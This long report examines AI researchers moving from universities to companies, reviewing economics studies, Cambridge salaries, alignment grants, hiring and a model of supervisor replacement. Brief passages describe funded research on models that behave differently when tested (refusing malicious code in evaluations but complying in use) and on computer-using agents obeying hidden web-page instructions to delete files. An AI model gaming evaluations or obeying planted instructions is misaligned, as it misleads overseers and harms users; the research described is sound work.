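Economists and other social scientists have used data on thousands of researchers to estimate how common moves from universities to companies are and what changes afterwards. They agree that these moves became more common in the 2010s and that researchers publish far fewer papers after moving. One study also found that students were harmed when their universities lost professors. Most of the data are North American, though, and none of the studies measures safety research.

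### Who moves, and how soon

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, tracked researchers by the affiliations on their papers. If someone's papers list a university until 2016 and Google from 2017, they record a move in 2017. They also tracked moves from companies to universities, so they could calculate the net flow, which is the number of researchers who leave universities for companies minus the number who go the other way. They plot the net flow by year but give no total. It grew over time, particularly from elite universities to technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

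The study used survival regression, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to find out who was most likely to move. Here "survival" means staying in academia. The method suits careers because many people have not moved by the time the data end. Someone with five years at a university might leave in the sixth, so that person shouldn't be recorded as a permanent academic. Survival regression uses the five known years without assuming whether or when the person leaves later.

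Their version, the Cox model, estimates a hazard, meaning the chance that someone moves at a given point in their career if they have not moved already:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard after t years, x is a characteristic such as the researcher's average citations, and β is the coefficient to be estimated. A positive coefficient means that researchers with a higher x tend to move sooner. A hypothetical coefficient of 0.4 would multiply the hazard by exp(0.4), or about 1.5, for each one-unit increase in x. If 2 per cent of researchers with a given x moved in a year, about 3 per cent of those one unit higher would.

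Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers who worked on deep learning were more likely to move to companies, and so were those with a high average citation impact. Companies were therefore gaining people universities would have wanted to keep. These findings don't explain why the researchers moved, since a company may have approached them or they may have applied.

Four years later, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues returned to the question in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), using OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications. Young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to leave. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* reports an estimate from a model based on nearly seven million papers. Researchers who were about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move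 to industry in the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

That figure compares highly cited young researchers with older, less cited ones, so the two groups differ in both age and citations. It is also a ratio, so the share who leave could still be small. If one in 5,000 of the older group moved each year, one in 50 of the younger group would, and most of the younger group would still be at a university the next year. The estimate is a reason to worry about losing a department's best young lecturers, but it is of little use for predicting departures among its staff as a whole.

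### Citations before and after a move

Companies hire highly cited people, so comparing citations in companies and universities would partly measure whom the companies chose. A difference-in-differences analysis instead compares the change in citations for researchers who move with the change for similar researchers who stay. If movers' citations rise from 10 a year to 14, while those of the researchers who stay rise from 8 to 10, the estimated effect of moving is four minus two, or two citations a year. The estimate is sound only if both groups' citations would have changed by the same amount without the move.

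With this method, Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' citation influence rose after they joined a company, but that the gain shrank the longer they stayed. The team interprets the decline as a sign that AI knowledge is becoming private. In their view, the public would have learned more from these researchers if they had stayed in academia.

The timing of job offers could produce some of the same pattern. If companies tend to hire people just after their most successful paper, citations will peak around the move and then fall, even for someone who would have had the same peak if they had stayed at a university. There is good evidence that success attracts offers.

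In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026), Miserocchi, Noray and Wu studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so the economists could compare accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and previous jobs. Luck plays a large part in which papers are accepted. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, a second review rejected about 60 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge co-wrote an analysis of that experiment.

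Having a paper accepted rather than rejected by ICLR raised an author's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 2.9 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, at 9.4 points in the third year, compared with about two points for established academics.

Universities are therefore most likely to lose people before they become supervisors. Thomas Bush, who had an ICLR paper, went on to a doctorate at Oxford, but one case does not contradict an average effect. Among female students and postdocs, having a paper accepted raised the chance of a tenure-track job, the American route to a permanent professorship, by about seven percentage points and had no lasting effect on moves to the six companies. Among men, it increased moves to the companies and had no positive effect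 on academic appointments.

### Papers and patents in American employment records

Studies that track researchers only through their papers lose sight of anyone who stops publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by linking publications to the US Census Bureau's employment records. It follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, whether or not they kept publishing.

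Companies employed 48 per cent of these researchers in 2001 and 68 per cent in 2019. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27 to 32 per cent. By 2019, universities employed fewer than a third of the researchers but still produced about two-thirds of the papers.

People enter the data when they publish their first paper, so a student who wrote one AI paper and then became a programmer counts as an AI researcher in industry. The 68 per cent therefore does not measure how many academics have left. The yearly rate of departure is more informative. Between about 2010 and 2021, it rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent of academic AI researchers, and from 4.4 to 6.6 per cent among those under 40.

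After 2017, the increase among younger researchers came from moves to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Akcigit and colleagues link the timing to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which Google researchers published that year. Companies with a lot of data and computing power benefited from it. Google was founded in 1998 and turned 20 in 2018, so some of the change may have occurred because Google began to count as an old company.

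They also estimated how a researcher's output changes after a move to industry, using moves made between 2004 and 2018. They compared people who left for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between academic employers in the same year. This is a better comparison than with people who never moved, because both groups were willing to change jobs.

| Outcome three years after the move | Coefficient | Meaning |
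|---|---|---|
| Published any paper that year | −0.30 | 30 percentage points less likely |
| Number of papers | −1.04 | About 65% fewer |
| Obtained any patent that year | 0.06 | 6 percentage points more likely |
| Number of patents | 1.84 | About 530% more |

The coefficients for papers and patents are on a logarithmic scale. Exp(−1.04) is about 0.35, so people who joined companies wrote about 35% as many papers as would otherwise have been expected. The two groups had followed similar paths before the move, which makes it more likely that the move caused the fall. The rise in patents looks very large partly because academics obtain so few.

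Miserocchi and colleagues reached a similar result with different data. They matched about 150,000 authors at computer science conferences with online professional profiles, and compared people who joined the six companies with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, those at the companies were publishing 57 per cent fewer papers, with 46 per cent fewer in AI and 65 per cent fewer in the rest of computer science. They roughly estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year.

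These figures are less reliable than the American ones. The researchers who joined the companies were already publishing more than the others before they moved, and their output was rising faster. Some of the fall would have happened anyway if they had been writing extra papers to attract an offer, but the true loss is larger if they had been on course to become even more productive. The paper is also a discussion paper that other researchers had not yet reviewed for a journal.

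The newer studies disagree about how moving to a company affects the quality of researchers' work, though the fall in the number of papers is better established. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found that researchers' work became less novel and had less impact after the move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people at the six companies became less likely to produce any cited work, but more likely to write an AI paper in the top tenth for citations. Both findings can be true if company researchers publish less overall and a few of their papers do very well. The 2021 finding of a temporary rise in citations therefore needs qualifying, because the result depends on whether a study measures a researcher's average paper or their chance of writing a highly cited one.

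### How many come back

About 70 per cent of the American researchers who left for industry were still there five years later. Up to 30 per cent may have returned to universities, though some could have dropped out of the employment records for other reasons, such as moving abroad. The figure covers all ranks, so it doesn't show how many became supervisors. Still, the possible return rate is high enough that counting only departures would overstate universities' losses.

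Publishing seems to make it easier to return to a university. In the data of Miserocchi and colleagues, people in industry who published a paper were more likely to move to a university the following year than those who did not. Among people outside the six companies, publishing an AI paper was associated with an increase of about half a percentage point in the chance of moving. Since most people publish much less after they join a company, returning probably gets harder with time. The link between publishing and returning is only an association, however, and people who hope to return may keep publishing for that reason.

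### The students left behind

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) counted 221 AI professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, an average of about 15 a year. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), Jin told a workshop at Stanford in 2019 that the movement had grown exponentially since 2010.

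The economists used these departures to study AI start-ups founded by students. Universities lost different numbers of professors at different times, so their graduates had unequal chances to learn from AI specialists. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was statistically significant when the departing professors had tenure, came from top universities or worked on deep learning.

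Gofman reports in *The AI brain drain*, written for Simon Business School, his own school, that undergraduates, master's students and doctoral students all founded fewer companies, but that the effect was largest for doctoral students. It was also strongest where the professor had left before the students enrolled.

Doctoral students probably suffered most because they depend most on one person. An undergraduate who misses a professor's lectures can take another course or read a textbook, but a doctoral student needs someone who can judge whether a research problem is worth several years and point out when an approach has already failed elsewhere. This is consistent with the explanation Gofman and Jin found most likely among several, that departures reduced the AI knowledge of future founders, which they found to be important for a successful start-up.

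This relationship may not be cause and effect, mainly because something else might have both led the professors to leave and discouraged the start-ups. A university in financial trouble could lose its best staff and cut its support for student companies in the same year. A boom at local technology companies could attract professors and also offer graduates jobs they prefer to starting a company. Gofman and Jin report additional evidence that such changes in a city or university are unlikely to explain their results.

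Students' choice of university is a harder explanation to rule out. A student who wants to found an AI company may avoid a department that has just lost its best-known AI professor and enrol at a rival. The first university would then produce fewer AI founders even if no student in the country had learned any less. This would also fit the finding that the effect was strongest among students who arrived after the departure. Gofman and Jin's results are therefore better evidence that a departure harms the university than that it harms the country.

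The enrolment pattern is the most useful part of the study for Cambridge. David Krueger's departure also seems to have hurt later applicants more than his existing students, and the American and Canadian data suggest this is common. People who never met a departing professor are the easiest to overlook because no university keeps a list of them.

### Applying the results to Cambridge

Researchers who hold university and company jobs at the same time are hard to classify in all of these data. Akcigit and colleagues assign each person to the job that pays most, so a professor who kept a university chair but earned more at Google would count as having left. Zoubin Ghahramani would probably count as a departure under this rule. Studies based on papers have a similar problem, because someone with two jobs may list either affiliation or both.

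Academics on leave also make these moves harder to count. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* names three economists who are on leave from their universities, Alexander Imas at Google and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek at Anthropic. Payroll data would show them moving to industry, though they may return. Recording Ghahramani as having left for industry would not distort a count of supervisors, but recording Carl Rasmussen that way would, because he still takes students.

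The share of American AI academics who held more than one job rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021, while the rate for scientists in general did not change. The true figures are higher, because the records leave out most consultancy work. Cambridge's dual posts are part of this wider pattern, but most academics in the American data had no recorded second job.

The American departure rate of 3.4 per cent needs similar care. It includes doctoral students with university jobs, who normally leave when they finish. It also counts anyone who leaves the university sector as joining industry, even if they go to a hospital or a nonprofit like the one that employed Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It excludes moves between universities, such as Krueger's to Montreal.

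Even if the rate did apply to supervisors, it would predict very little about one department. At that rate, a group with seven supervisors would lose one to industry about every four years. Samuel Albanie is the only senior machine learning academic confirmed to have fully left Cambridge for a company in recent years, which is consistent with that rate and with rates well above or below it. The alumni list, which includes 20 people at Google and OpenAI, isn't enough to determine the rate either.

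A departure could do more or less damage in Britain than in the United States because the two countries' universities work differently. American doctoral students often join a department and choose a supervisor later, so if one professor leaves they may find another. Applicants to the Machine Learning Group choose from a list of named supervisors, so a departure removes an option before they apply. But a British doctorate is usually shorter, so fewer students are partway through one when a supervisor leaves. American tenure has no exact British equivalent, so it is unclear whether the result for tenured professors should apply to Cambridge's professors, its lecturers or both.

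The data are also too old to cover the period that matters most for this field. The American employment records end in 2021, and Gofman and Jin's data on departures end in 2018. Krueger and Albanie both left Cambridge later. Demand for AI researchers has since grown, so these studies may understate how many now leave. The conference study's six companies are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so it counts a move to OpenAI or Anthropic as a move to an ordinary company.

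Counts of start-ups and citations are poor measures of safety research. The explanation for the start-up result may apply to safety research better than the result itself does. If students learn less about AI when a specialist leaves, they will be less able to apply it to anything, including a thesis on alignment. The effect on safety research could be larger than the effect on start-ups, because a founder can hire people with the missing skills and a doctoral student can't. It could also be smaller, because newcomers to safety research have other sources of training, such as the MATS programme.

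It is equally uncertain whether the fall in publishing applies to safety researchers. A company may be willing to publish a method for detecting deceptive models, since it gains little from secrecy and may benefit if competitors use the method. It may be less willing to publish a study that makes its own product look dangerous. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that universities are well placed to do long-term work on robustness, alignment and safety, which "may receive less emphasis under commercial incentives". That is a reasonable argument for keeping such work in universities, but they did not test it.

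UK researchers make up between 3 and 6 per cent of the 150,000 in the conference study, or roughly 4,500 to 9,000 people, but its main results pool all countries. A separate UK estimate from the same data would be an inexpensive first step. It would show whether UK researchers leave at a similar rate and whether their publishing falls as much, but not what happens to their students.

A study of UK academic capacity would have to follow supervisors and doctoral students together. Researchers could link the staff records that universities submit to the Higher Education Statistics Agency with tax records and doctoral thesis catalogues to identify every machine learning supervisor who has left a UK university or taken a company post since about 2010. They would record full departures, dual posts, long leave and moves abroad separately. A difference-in-differences analysis could then compare the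 affected departments with similar ones that lost nobody, by counting the students who start and finish a doctorate in technical safety research over the following five years, including those supervised by a replacement.

Such a study would also need to trace applicants, since some who would have joined Krueger's lab may have done the same work at another UK university. The hardest problem would be the small sample, because few British academics supervise alignment research and only some of them have left. The researchers would probably have to estimate the effect of losing any machine learning supervisor, then check whether the number of safety theses fell by more or less than the number of other machine learning theses.

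## Pay, computing, grants and hiring: what UK universities can offer

Cambridge pays new assistant professors just under £60,000 a year at most, and machine learning researchers get the same rates as anyone else on that grade. UK universities can compete for more public money for safety research than they could in early 2024, but much of it goes to short projects. None of Cambridge's confirmed new lecturers since early 2024 is known for alignment research.

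### Cambridge pay and the competition

Cambridge offered an assistant professor of computer science between £47,389 and £59,966 for a job that closed to applicants in December 2025 (University of Cambridge, *University Assistant/Associate Professor in Algorithms and Complexity*, 2025). Someone with more experience could start as an associate professor, but the maximum salary was only about £7,500 higher.

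Postdoctoral researchers earn less and have much shorter contracts. In August 2026, Rich Turner's team was looking for a researcher to develop AI weather forecasts for farmers in Africa. The University of Cambridge's job advertisement, *Research Associate in Machine Learning (Fixed Term)* (2026), lists a maximum salary of £46,049 and guarantees funding only until March 2028, so someone who started in November 2026 would need a new contract after 17 months. In May, a machine learning systems laboratory offered the same maximum salary for 18 months, according to the university's *Research Assistant/ Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026).

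| Post | Date | Annual pay | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge research assistant or associate, machine learning systems | May 2026 | £33,002–£46,049 | 18 months at first |
| Cambridge research associate, machine learning | August 2026 | £37,694–£46,049 | Until March 2028 at first |
| Cambridge assistant professor, computer science | December 2025 | £47,389–£59,966 | Until retirement age, after five years' probation |
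| Cambridge associate professor, computer science | December 2025 | £63,606–£67,468 | As above |
| OpenAI head of preparedness | December 2025 | $555,000 | Equity on top of salary |

At $1.33 to the pound, the base salary for the OpenAI job is about seven times the most that a new assistant professor at Cambridge can earn. The comparison is extreme because the job involved running the company's work on catastrophic risks. A researcher who joined Google DeepMind in London straight from a postdoctoral job would probably earn far less. AISI is a closer competitor for most Cambridge researchers, but The Star reported that it also has trouble matching the companies' pay. Measuring how far Cambridge's pay falls below AISI's or Google DeepMind's would require adverts for London jobs of similar seniority.

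Cambridge has limited room to raise a salary offer. The University of Cambridge's *Single salary spine as at 1 March 2025* (2025) places assistant professors in every subject on Grade 9. Its *University Assistant/Associate Professor* (2024) lists a salary of £45,585 to £57,696 in computer science, the same range the university offered for two jobs in human-inspired AI that July. By December 2025 the range had risen by about 4 per cent.

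A lecturer's income can exceed their salary on the university pay scale. Many Cambridge academics also teach for a college, which pays them an additional salary and may provide free meals or help with a home loan, though new staff aren't guaranteed a college post. The university's rules on inventions are generous to the inventor. Academics can also keep what they earn from consultancy, so a company can pay for some of their time without hiring them away. These benefits narrow the pay gap between universities and companies and make a dual post more attractive than resigning.

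Working conditions are also part of what universities can offer. Computer science lecturers at Cambridge give an average of just under 30 hours of lectures a year, roughly one undergraduate course and one master's module. They also have to prepare those lectures, mark exams, interview applicants and raise money, but they largely choose their own research. Unlike most company researchers, they have jobs that are secure until retirement.

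### Visa costs for overseas recruits

A researcher from abroad usually needs a visa and must pay the health surcharge, which gives migrants access to the National Health Service. For its 2025 computer science post, the University of Cambridge offered to pay both costs for the new lecturer, and the department would pay them for close family. The surcharge applies to each person for each year of the visa, so the department could pay more than the university if the lecturer has a partner and two children.

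This offer removes one disadvantage of moving to Britain, at least for lecturers in that department. The advert for Turner's postdoctoral researcher doesn't mention help with visa costs, though the university may provide it anyway. A postdoc would find those costs harder to meet, because the salary is lower and the contract lasts less than two years.

### The reasons people give

The size of the pay gap doesn't show that people leave because of pay. Alex Davies said DeepMind's values and its chief executive had attracted him. Geoffrey Irving joined AISI because he thought coordination on AI needed more resources, and he is leaving for family reasons. Neil Lawrence, who moved from Amazon to Cambridge, said he was excited by the university's expertise "in all aspects of systems and data".

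None of the three mentioned money in those statements. But the statements all appeared on websites run by an employer or a former university, where few people would say they had moved for the salary. An anonymous survey of UK machine learning researchers, including those who turned down company jobs, would be much better evidence.

The American employment records show that, after 2017, the growth in departures among younger academics came from moves to large, established companies. These companies had the most computing power and could also afford the highest salaries, so the pattern fits equally well with researchers moving to get access to computing power or moving for pay.

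### Computing

A new group could have very little computing power. In 2021, David Krueger's lab had fewer than two graphics processing units (GPUs) per member, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and none of them was state of the art. Researchers train most AI models on these specialised chips.

Memory is often the main limit. A language model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns, takes up about 14 gigabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the program also has to store its adjustments. That comes to 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on one of the best Nvidia chips of 2021. Two older chips would have been enough for small game-playing programs, like the one that ran past the coin in the lab's experiment, but not for training a language model of that size in the usual way.

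A lecturer who joined Cambridge today might be better off. The computer science department negotiates a start-up package with each new lecturer. The package can pay for equipment, conferences and doctoral students, but it has to last until the lecturer wins a grant, so buying chips leaves less money for students.

The national AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that Nitarshan Rajkumar helped create, should reduce academics' need to buy chips. For a doctoral student, the length of an award of computing time matters as much as its size, because three months on a supercomputer might be enough to finish one experiment, but a student can't plan a four-year thesis around it.

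Grants can also include computing. When the government launched the Alignment Project, an alignment research fund led by AISI, in July 2025, Amazon Web Services promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government. An equal split among the 60 projects that later won grants would give each about £83,000. If an hour on one leading chip cost £3, each project could run three chips day and night for about a year. That would be much more than Krueger's lab had in 2021, but still a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's resources.

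The fund also offers credits for companies' models, which researchers query over the internet. The credits are useful for testing whether a chatbot agrees with mistaken users, since the researcher needs only its answers. They don't help with work on probes like that of Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Krueger, because a probe reads the model's internal activity. That work requires a model researchers can run themselves and the chips to run it on.

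### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the largest recent source of public money in the UK specifically for alignment. It opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million and closed to applications on 10 September, according to *How to apply* from the AI Security Institute (AISI). It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and fewer than one in thirteen succeeded. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and chose 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

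The fund had grown to £27 million by the time the government announced the winners in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, to OpenAI. Other supporters include Anthropic, UKRI and CIFAR, which also funds Krueger's chair.

The Alignment Project opened with £15 million, or about $20 million at $1.33 to the pound. Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the year before the launch, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, which gives the figure from an analysis by Transformer, a publication largely funded by Open Philanthropy. Philanthropists had paid for nearly all of Krueger's work at Cambridge, so a public fund this large is a real change for anyone who wants to start a similar group.

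If AISI awarded the whole £27 million, the average grant was £450,000. That would cover nearly ten years of a Cambridge postdoc's salary at the top of the scale, before pension contributions, overheads or computing. A group could use it to employ two or three researchers for a couple of years, but not to create a permanent lectureship.

UK universities competed for this money with applicants from other countries. The 60 projects are in eight countries, and neither announcement gives a total for the UK or for Cambridge. The three projects that AISI described in detail are all led from North America: one at LawZero (the nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded), one by economists at Yale and MIT, and one at Stanford. AISI chose them to illustrate the range of subjects, so they aren't evidence of the UK's share.

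The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, won enough money to employ five researchers full time for two years. They will study whether models can tell when someone is testing them, and change their behaviour when they can. For example, a model might refuse to write malicious code in a test but agree once people are using it, which would make the test misleading. AISI's own tests could be misleading for the same reason. The team plans to publish its methods and data, which AISI and Cambridge students could use, but the supervisors and the experience the five researchers gain will be in Germany.

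AISI also gives each project access to an alignment expert, who helps shape it and discusses problems as they arise. This could be particularly useful at a university that has lost its specialist. A statistician there could win an alignment research grant and get specialist advice from AISI, although the adviser would not replace a doctoral supervisor.

In February 2026 both the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government said that a second round would open that summer. By August AISI's *The Alignment Project* page said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026. AISI gave no reason there, but said it expected to run other grant programmes for academics. A department that had planned to hire an alignment researcher and use the second round to pay for a team would have had to find other funding. The first round's money may also run out well before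 a student who started in October 2026 could finish a PhD.

### Other public funders

Cambridge did poorly in an earlier AI Security Institute competition whose full results are public. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 grants of up to £200,000 for research on the risks AI creates for public services, infrastructure and society. More than 300 applicants sought them. Seventeen of the winning projects involve a UK university. Oxford and Edinburgh are each involved in three, and Cambridge in one, which it shares with Anglia Ruskin University.

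The Cambridge project concerns the ethical use of AI in the public sector, including the people and organisations that use it, so most of it probably falls outside technical safety research. Some of the other projects are clearly technical safety research, including an Oxford team's study of AI agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, such an agent might obey it. The team wants to test for failures like this and certify agents that avoid them.

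These grants were for "seed" projects, and AISI expected results within about twelve months. Even if every project had received the maximum, the total would have been £4 million. One competition is also weak evidence of Cambridge's strength in safety research, partly because its subject was society's resilience rather than alignment and the number of Cambridge applicants is unknown.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for academics and nonprofits in any country. The timetable in AISI's *Grants* suggests an applicant could have a decision in about ten weeks, which is useful in a field where a model can be out of date within a year. However, AISI normally reimburses each month's costs after researchers report their progress. A university can pay salaries while it waits for the money, which gives it an advantage over a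 small nonprofit.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which is larger than any of these schemes. As part of it, nine teams across the UK are developing mathematical methods to measure how safe an AI system is, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For a program that controls a power grid, for example, researchers might try to prove that the chance of an overload is below one in a million a year. The proof would apply to the real grid only to the extent that its mathematical description of the grid was accurate.

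Oxford leads two of ARIA's projects and has won AISI grants, which is good evidence that at least one UK university can win competitive public funding for technical safety research. The UK may therefore lose less than Cambridge does, particularly if students who would have worked with Krueger apply to Oxford instead.

### Turning grants into doctoral places

The University of Cambridge told applicants for its computer science post that UK funders generally don't pay for studentships through ordinary research grants. More grants therefore don't automatically mean more doctoral students. Lecturers use their grants mainly to hire postdoctoral researchers. Zoubin Ghahramani's Turing fellowship, for instance, has paid for a researcher in Cambridge while he takes no new students.

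Most doctoral funding in the computer science department goes to applicants on merit, whoever their supervisor will be. A new lecturer in alignment could therefore attract funded students before winning any grants. Centres for doctoral training provide further places, but usually only in particular subjects. A lecturer can also use some grants to hire research assistants, who may then apply to register for a PhD.

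The department has about 180 doctoral students and 52 lecturers and professors, or about 3.5 students for each academic. Krueger had seven at the start of 2023, though he was in a different department and had private grants to support them. On these figures, a typical replacement would train about half as many students at a time, so Cambridge would need two new lecturers, both working on alignment, to restore the places it lost when he resigned.

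### DeepMind's professorship and two returns from industry

Companies also pay for academic posts at Cambridge. In 2019 Lawrence became the first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, a post supported by a gift from DeepMind. He had spent three years as director of machine learning at Amazon's Cambridge office, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*. Before that, he took his PhD at Cambridge and worked at Microsoft's laboratory in the city and at the University of Manchester.

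Lawrence has worked in both universities and industry more than once, so a study that ended in 2018 would have recorded him as a loss to industry. His return was not quite a gain of one professor for UK universities, because he had also held a chair at Sheffield, where he kept only a visiting position. His research was on probabilistic models with uses in biology, health and developing countries. It overlaps with technical safety research under a broad definition, but he was not an alignment researcher.

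Ferenc Huszár also returned to Cambridge after working in industry. His return is more directly connected to safety, because he co-supervised Rajkumar with Krueger and works with Ghahramani on the Turing fellowship's robust AI programme.

DeepMind's gifts have paid for teaching as well. In 2019, the company agreed to support four master's students from underrepresented groups. Another donation created a five-year fellowship for a researcher who would teach and supervise postgraduates and encourage Black students to enter computer science, according to the University of Cambridge's *DeepMind Academic Fellow in Computer Science (Fixed Term)*. DeepMind hires researchers from Cambridge, but it has also increased the number of people who can teach there, whether or not its funding affects their independence.

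Company money can influence which subjects gain staff. Toyota part-funded the assistant professorship in machine learning that Cambridge advertised in July 2025. The university said it would prioritise candidates well placed to work with Toyota on modelling, prediction and decision-making with real-world data. An expert in uncertainty could fit that description more easily than a specialist in deceptive language models, because a car's software has to detect when its predictions are unreliable. Toyota's contribution also makes it less likely that the job is simply Samuel Albanie's old post.

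### Who Cambridge has hired since 2024

The computer science department's recent appointees give subjects other than AI safety as their main subject. Rika Antonova, who joined in October 2024, works on how robots learn to handle objects. In 2025 the University of Cambridge announced that Dong Ma, who works on wearable computing, and Katie Seaborn, who works on human-computer interaction, would join in early 2026. All three add to the department's teaching and can supervise students.

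The clearest gain for safety research is the appointment of Umang Bhatt, which was outside both departments. He came from New York University to be an assistant professor in trustworthy AI, according to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. He has worked on making AI systems transparent, fair and accountable. Work on transparency is part of technical safety research if it helps people check what a system is doing, but work on fairness often concerns other problems.

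Bhatt's centre advertised in July 2024 for two assistant professors to lead new master's and doctoral courses in human-inspired AI, starting in October 2025. It probably appointed Bhatt and Ariel Goldstein, a cognitive scientist. If so, Cambridge gained doctoral places as well as staff. But the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (CHIA) x 2 (Fixed Term)* (2024) describes temporary jobs, so the centre may have to find new supervisors when the contracts end.

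| Post | Date | Result | Technical safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | October 2024 | Rika Antonova | Not the main subject |
| Trustworthy AI | Probably 2024 or 2025 | Umang Bhatt | Yes, under a broad definition |
| Machine learning | Advertised by February 2025 and in July 2025 | Appointment unconfirmed | Depends on the candidate |
| Responsible machine learning | Advertised July 2025 | Appointment unconfirmed | One of several possible subjects |
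| Wearable computing | January 2026 | Dong Ma | No |
| Human-computer interaction | February 2026 | Katie Seaborn | Not the main subject |
| Algorithms and complexity | Closed December 2025 | Appointment unconfirmed | Unlikely |

The institute's other new staff include Lucius Caviola, who studies the psychology of moral decisions and the effects of AI on society, and Alexandru Marcoci, who works on AI's effects on democratic institutions. Their work matters to AI policy, but a student who wanted to develop better ways to detect deceptive models would need a different supervisor.

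The two engineering posts were the best opportunities to replace Krueger and Albanie. Cambridge planned interviews for the responsible machine learning job in August and September 2025, and for the general machine learning job in early November. Applicants had two weeks to apply for the first job and two months for the second, and the shorter window may have reduced the number of good candidates from abroad. The responsible machine learning job also involves teaching on master's courses in machine learning and in AI ethics, so the person who took it may have less time for doctoral students.

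If both searches succeeded, the Department of Engineering has two new machine learning lecturers, as many as it lost when Krueger and Albanie resigned. Teaching would largely recover, since either recruit could lecture on the master's course. Supervision in alignment would recover only if at least one of them works on alignment, which the adverts did not require.

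## Whether the moves reduce UK academic capacity: a simple model and three positions

UK universities lose one person when a new graduate leaves, but when a supervisor leaves they also lose the places of everyone that supervisor would have trained, unless the university appoints someone else in the same subject. Simple arithmetic shows the size of the difference.

### How many people a supervisor must train

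Suppose a supervisor trains n people over a career, and a share s of them later hold UK academic posts. The expected number of successors is:

successors = n × s

The supervisor must therefore train 1/s people to produce one successor. On the Machine Learning Group's alumni list, 12 of 109 former members work at UK universities, so s is about 0.11 and the supervisor must train about nine people.

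An academic in Cambridge's computer science department has about 3.5 doctoral students at a time. If each student takes four years, nine finish in just over ten years, and about 26 over a thirty-year career. At the alumni list's rate, roughly three of the 26 would end up at UK universities, so a department can replace its staff even if most of its graduates go to companies and foreign universities.

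Nine trainees produce one successor only on average. If each trainee independently has an 11 per cent chance of getting a UK academic post, the chance that none of the nine gets one is 0.89 to the power of nine, or about 35 per cent. A supervisor would have to train 20 people to have a 90 per cent chance of at least one successor. On these assumptions, there was about a 56 per cent chance that at least one of David Krueger's seven doctoral students would get a UK academic post.

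The share is also rough. Some of the 12 may hold research posts that never lead to supervising anyone. If only half of them become supervisors, the number of trainees needed doubles to 18, and an average computer science supervisor would take about 21 years to train that many. The alumni list also covers many years of graduates, and today's students face a different job market.

BCG, a consulting firm, examined the published list of former members of David Baker's protein design laboratory in Seattle and found that 45 to 50 per cent had stayed in academia. The figure for Cambridge's Machine Learning Group is only slightly lower, at 41 per cent, even though AI companies compete hard for its graduates. This suggests that the share s is so small because 33 of the group's 45 academics work abroad. If all 45 worked in the UK, a supervisor would need to train only two or three people to produce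 a successor.

### Arrivals from abroad and the share who work on safety

Universities can also appoint people who trained elsewhere. Krueger came from Montreal, and Zoubin Ghahramani took his doctorate at MIT. Many trainees, on the other hand, will never work on safety. Both facts fit into a longer formula for the number of people a supervisor must train:

n = (1 − m) / (s × q)

Let m be the share of new UK safety supervisors who trained abroad, and q the share of a supervisor's trainees who go on to work on safety. No university publishes either number, so any values are guesses. If half of new supervisors come from abroad and every trainee works on safety, n falls from nine to between four and five. If half still come from abroad but only one trainee in ten works on safety, n rises to about 45, which is more than the 26 people an average supervisor trains in a career.

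An ordinary machine learning group would therefore struggle to replace a safety supervisor, while a specialist lab could do it easily. This difference is probably smaller in practice, because researchers change subject. David Duvenaud and Adrià Garriga-Alonso both trained in Bayesian methods and did their best-known safety work later, so a count of safety theses would have missed them.

Under the formula, the loss when a supervisor leaves depends heavily on whether the university replaces them. Krueger's lab could admit just under two students a year. Over another 25 years, it would have trained about 44 people, and at the alumni list's rate about five of them would have become UK academics. If Cambridge had opened an equivalent lab three years after he left, the loss would have been about five student places, or roughly half a future academic. When a graduate takes a job at Google, UK universities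 lose about a tenth of a future academic on average, because most graduates would not have stayed in UK academia anyway.

### Where technical safety researchers work

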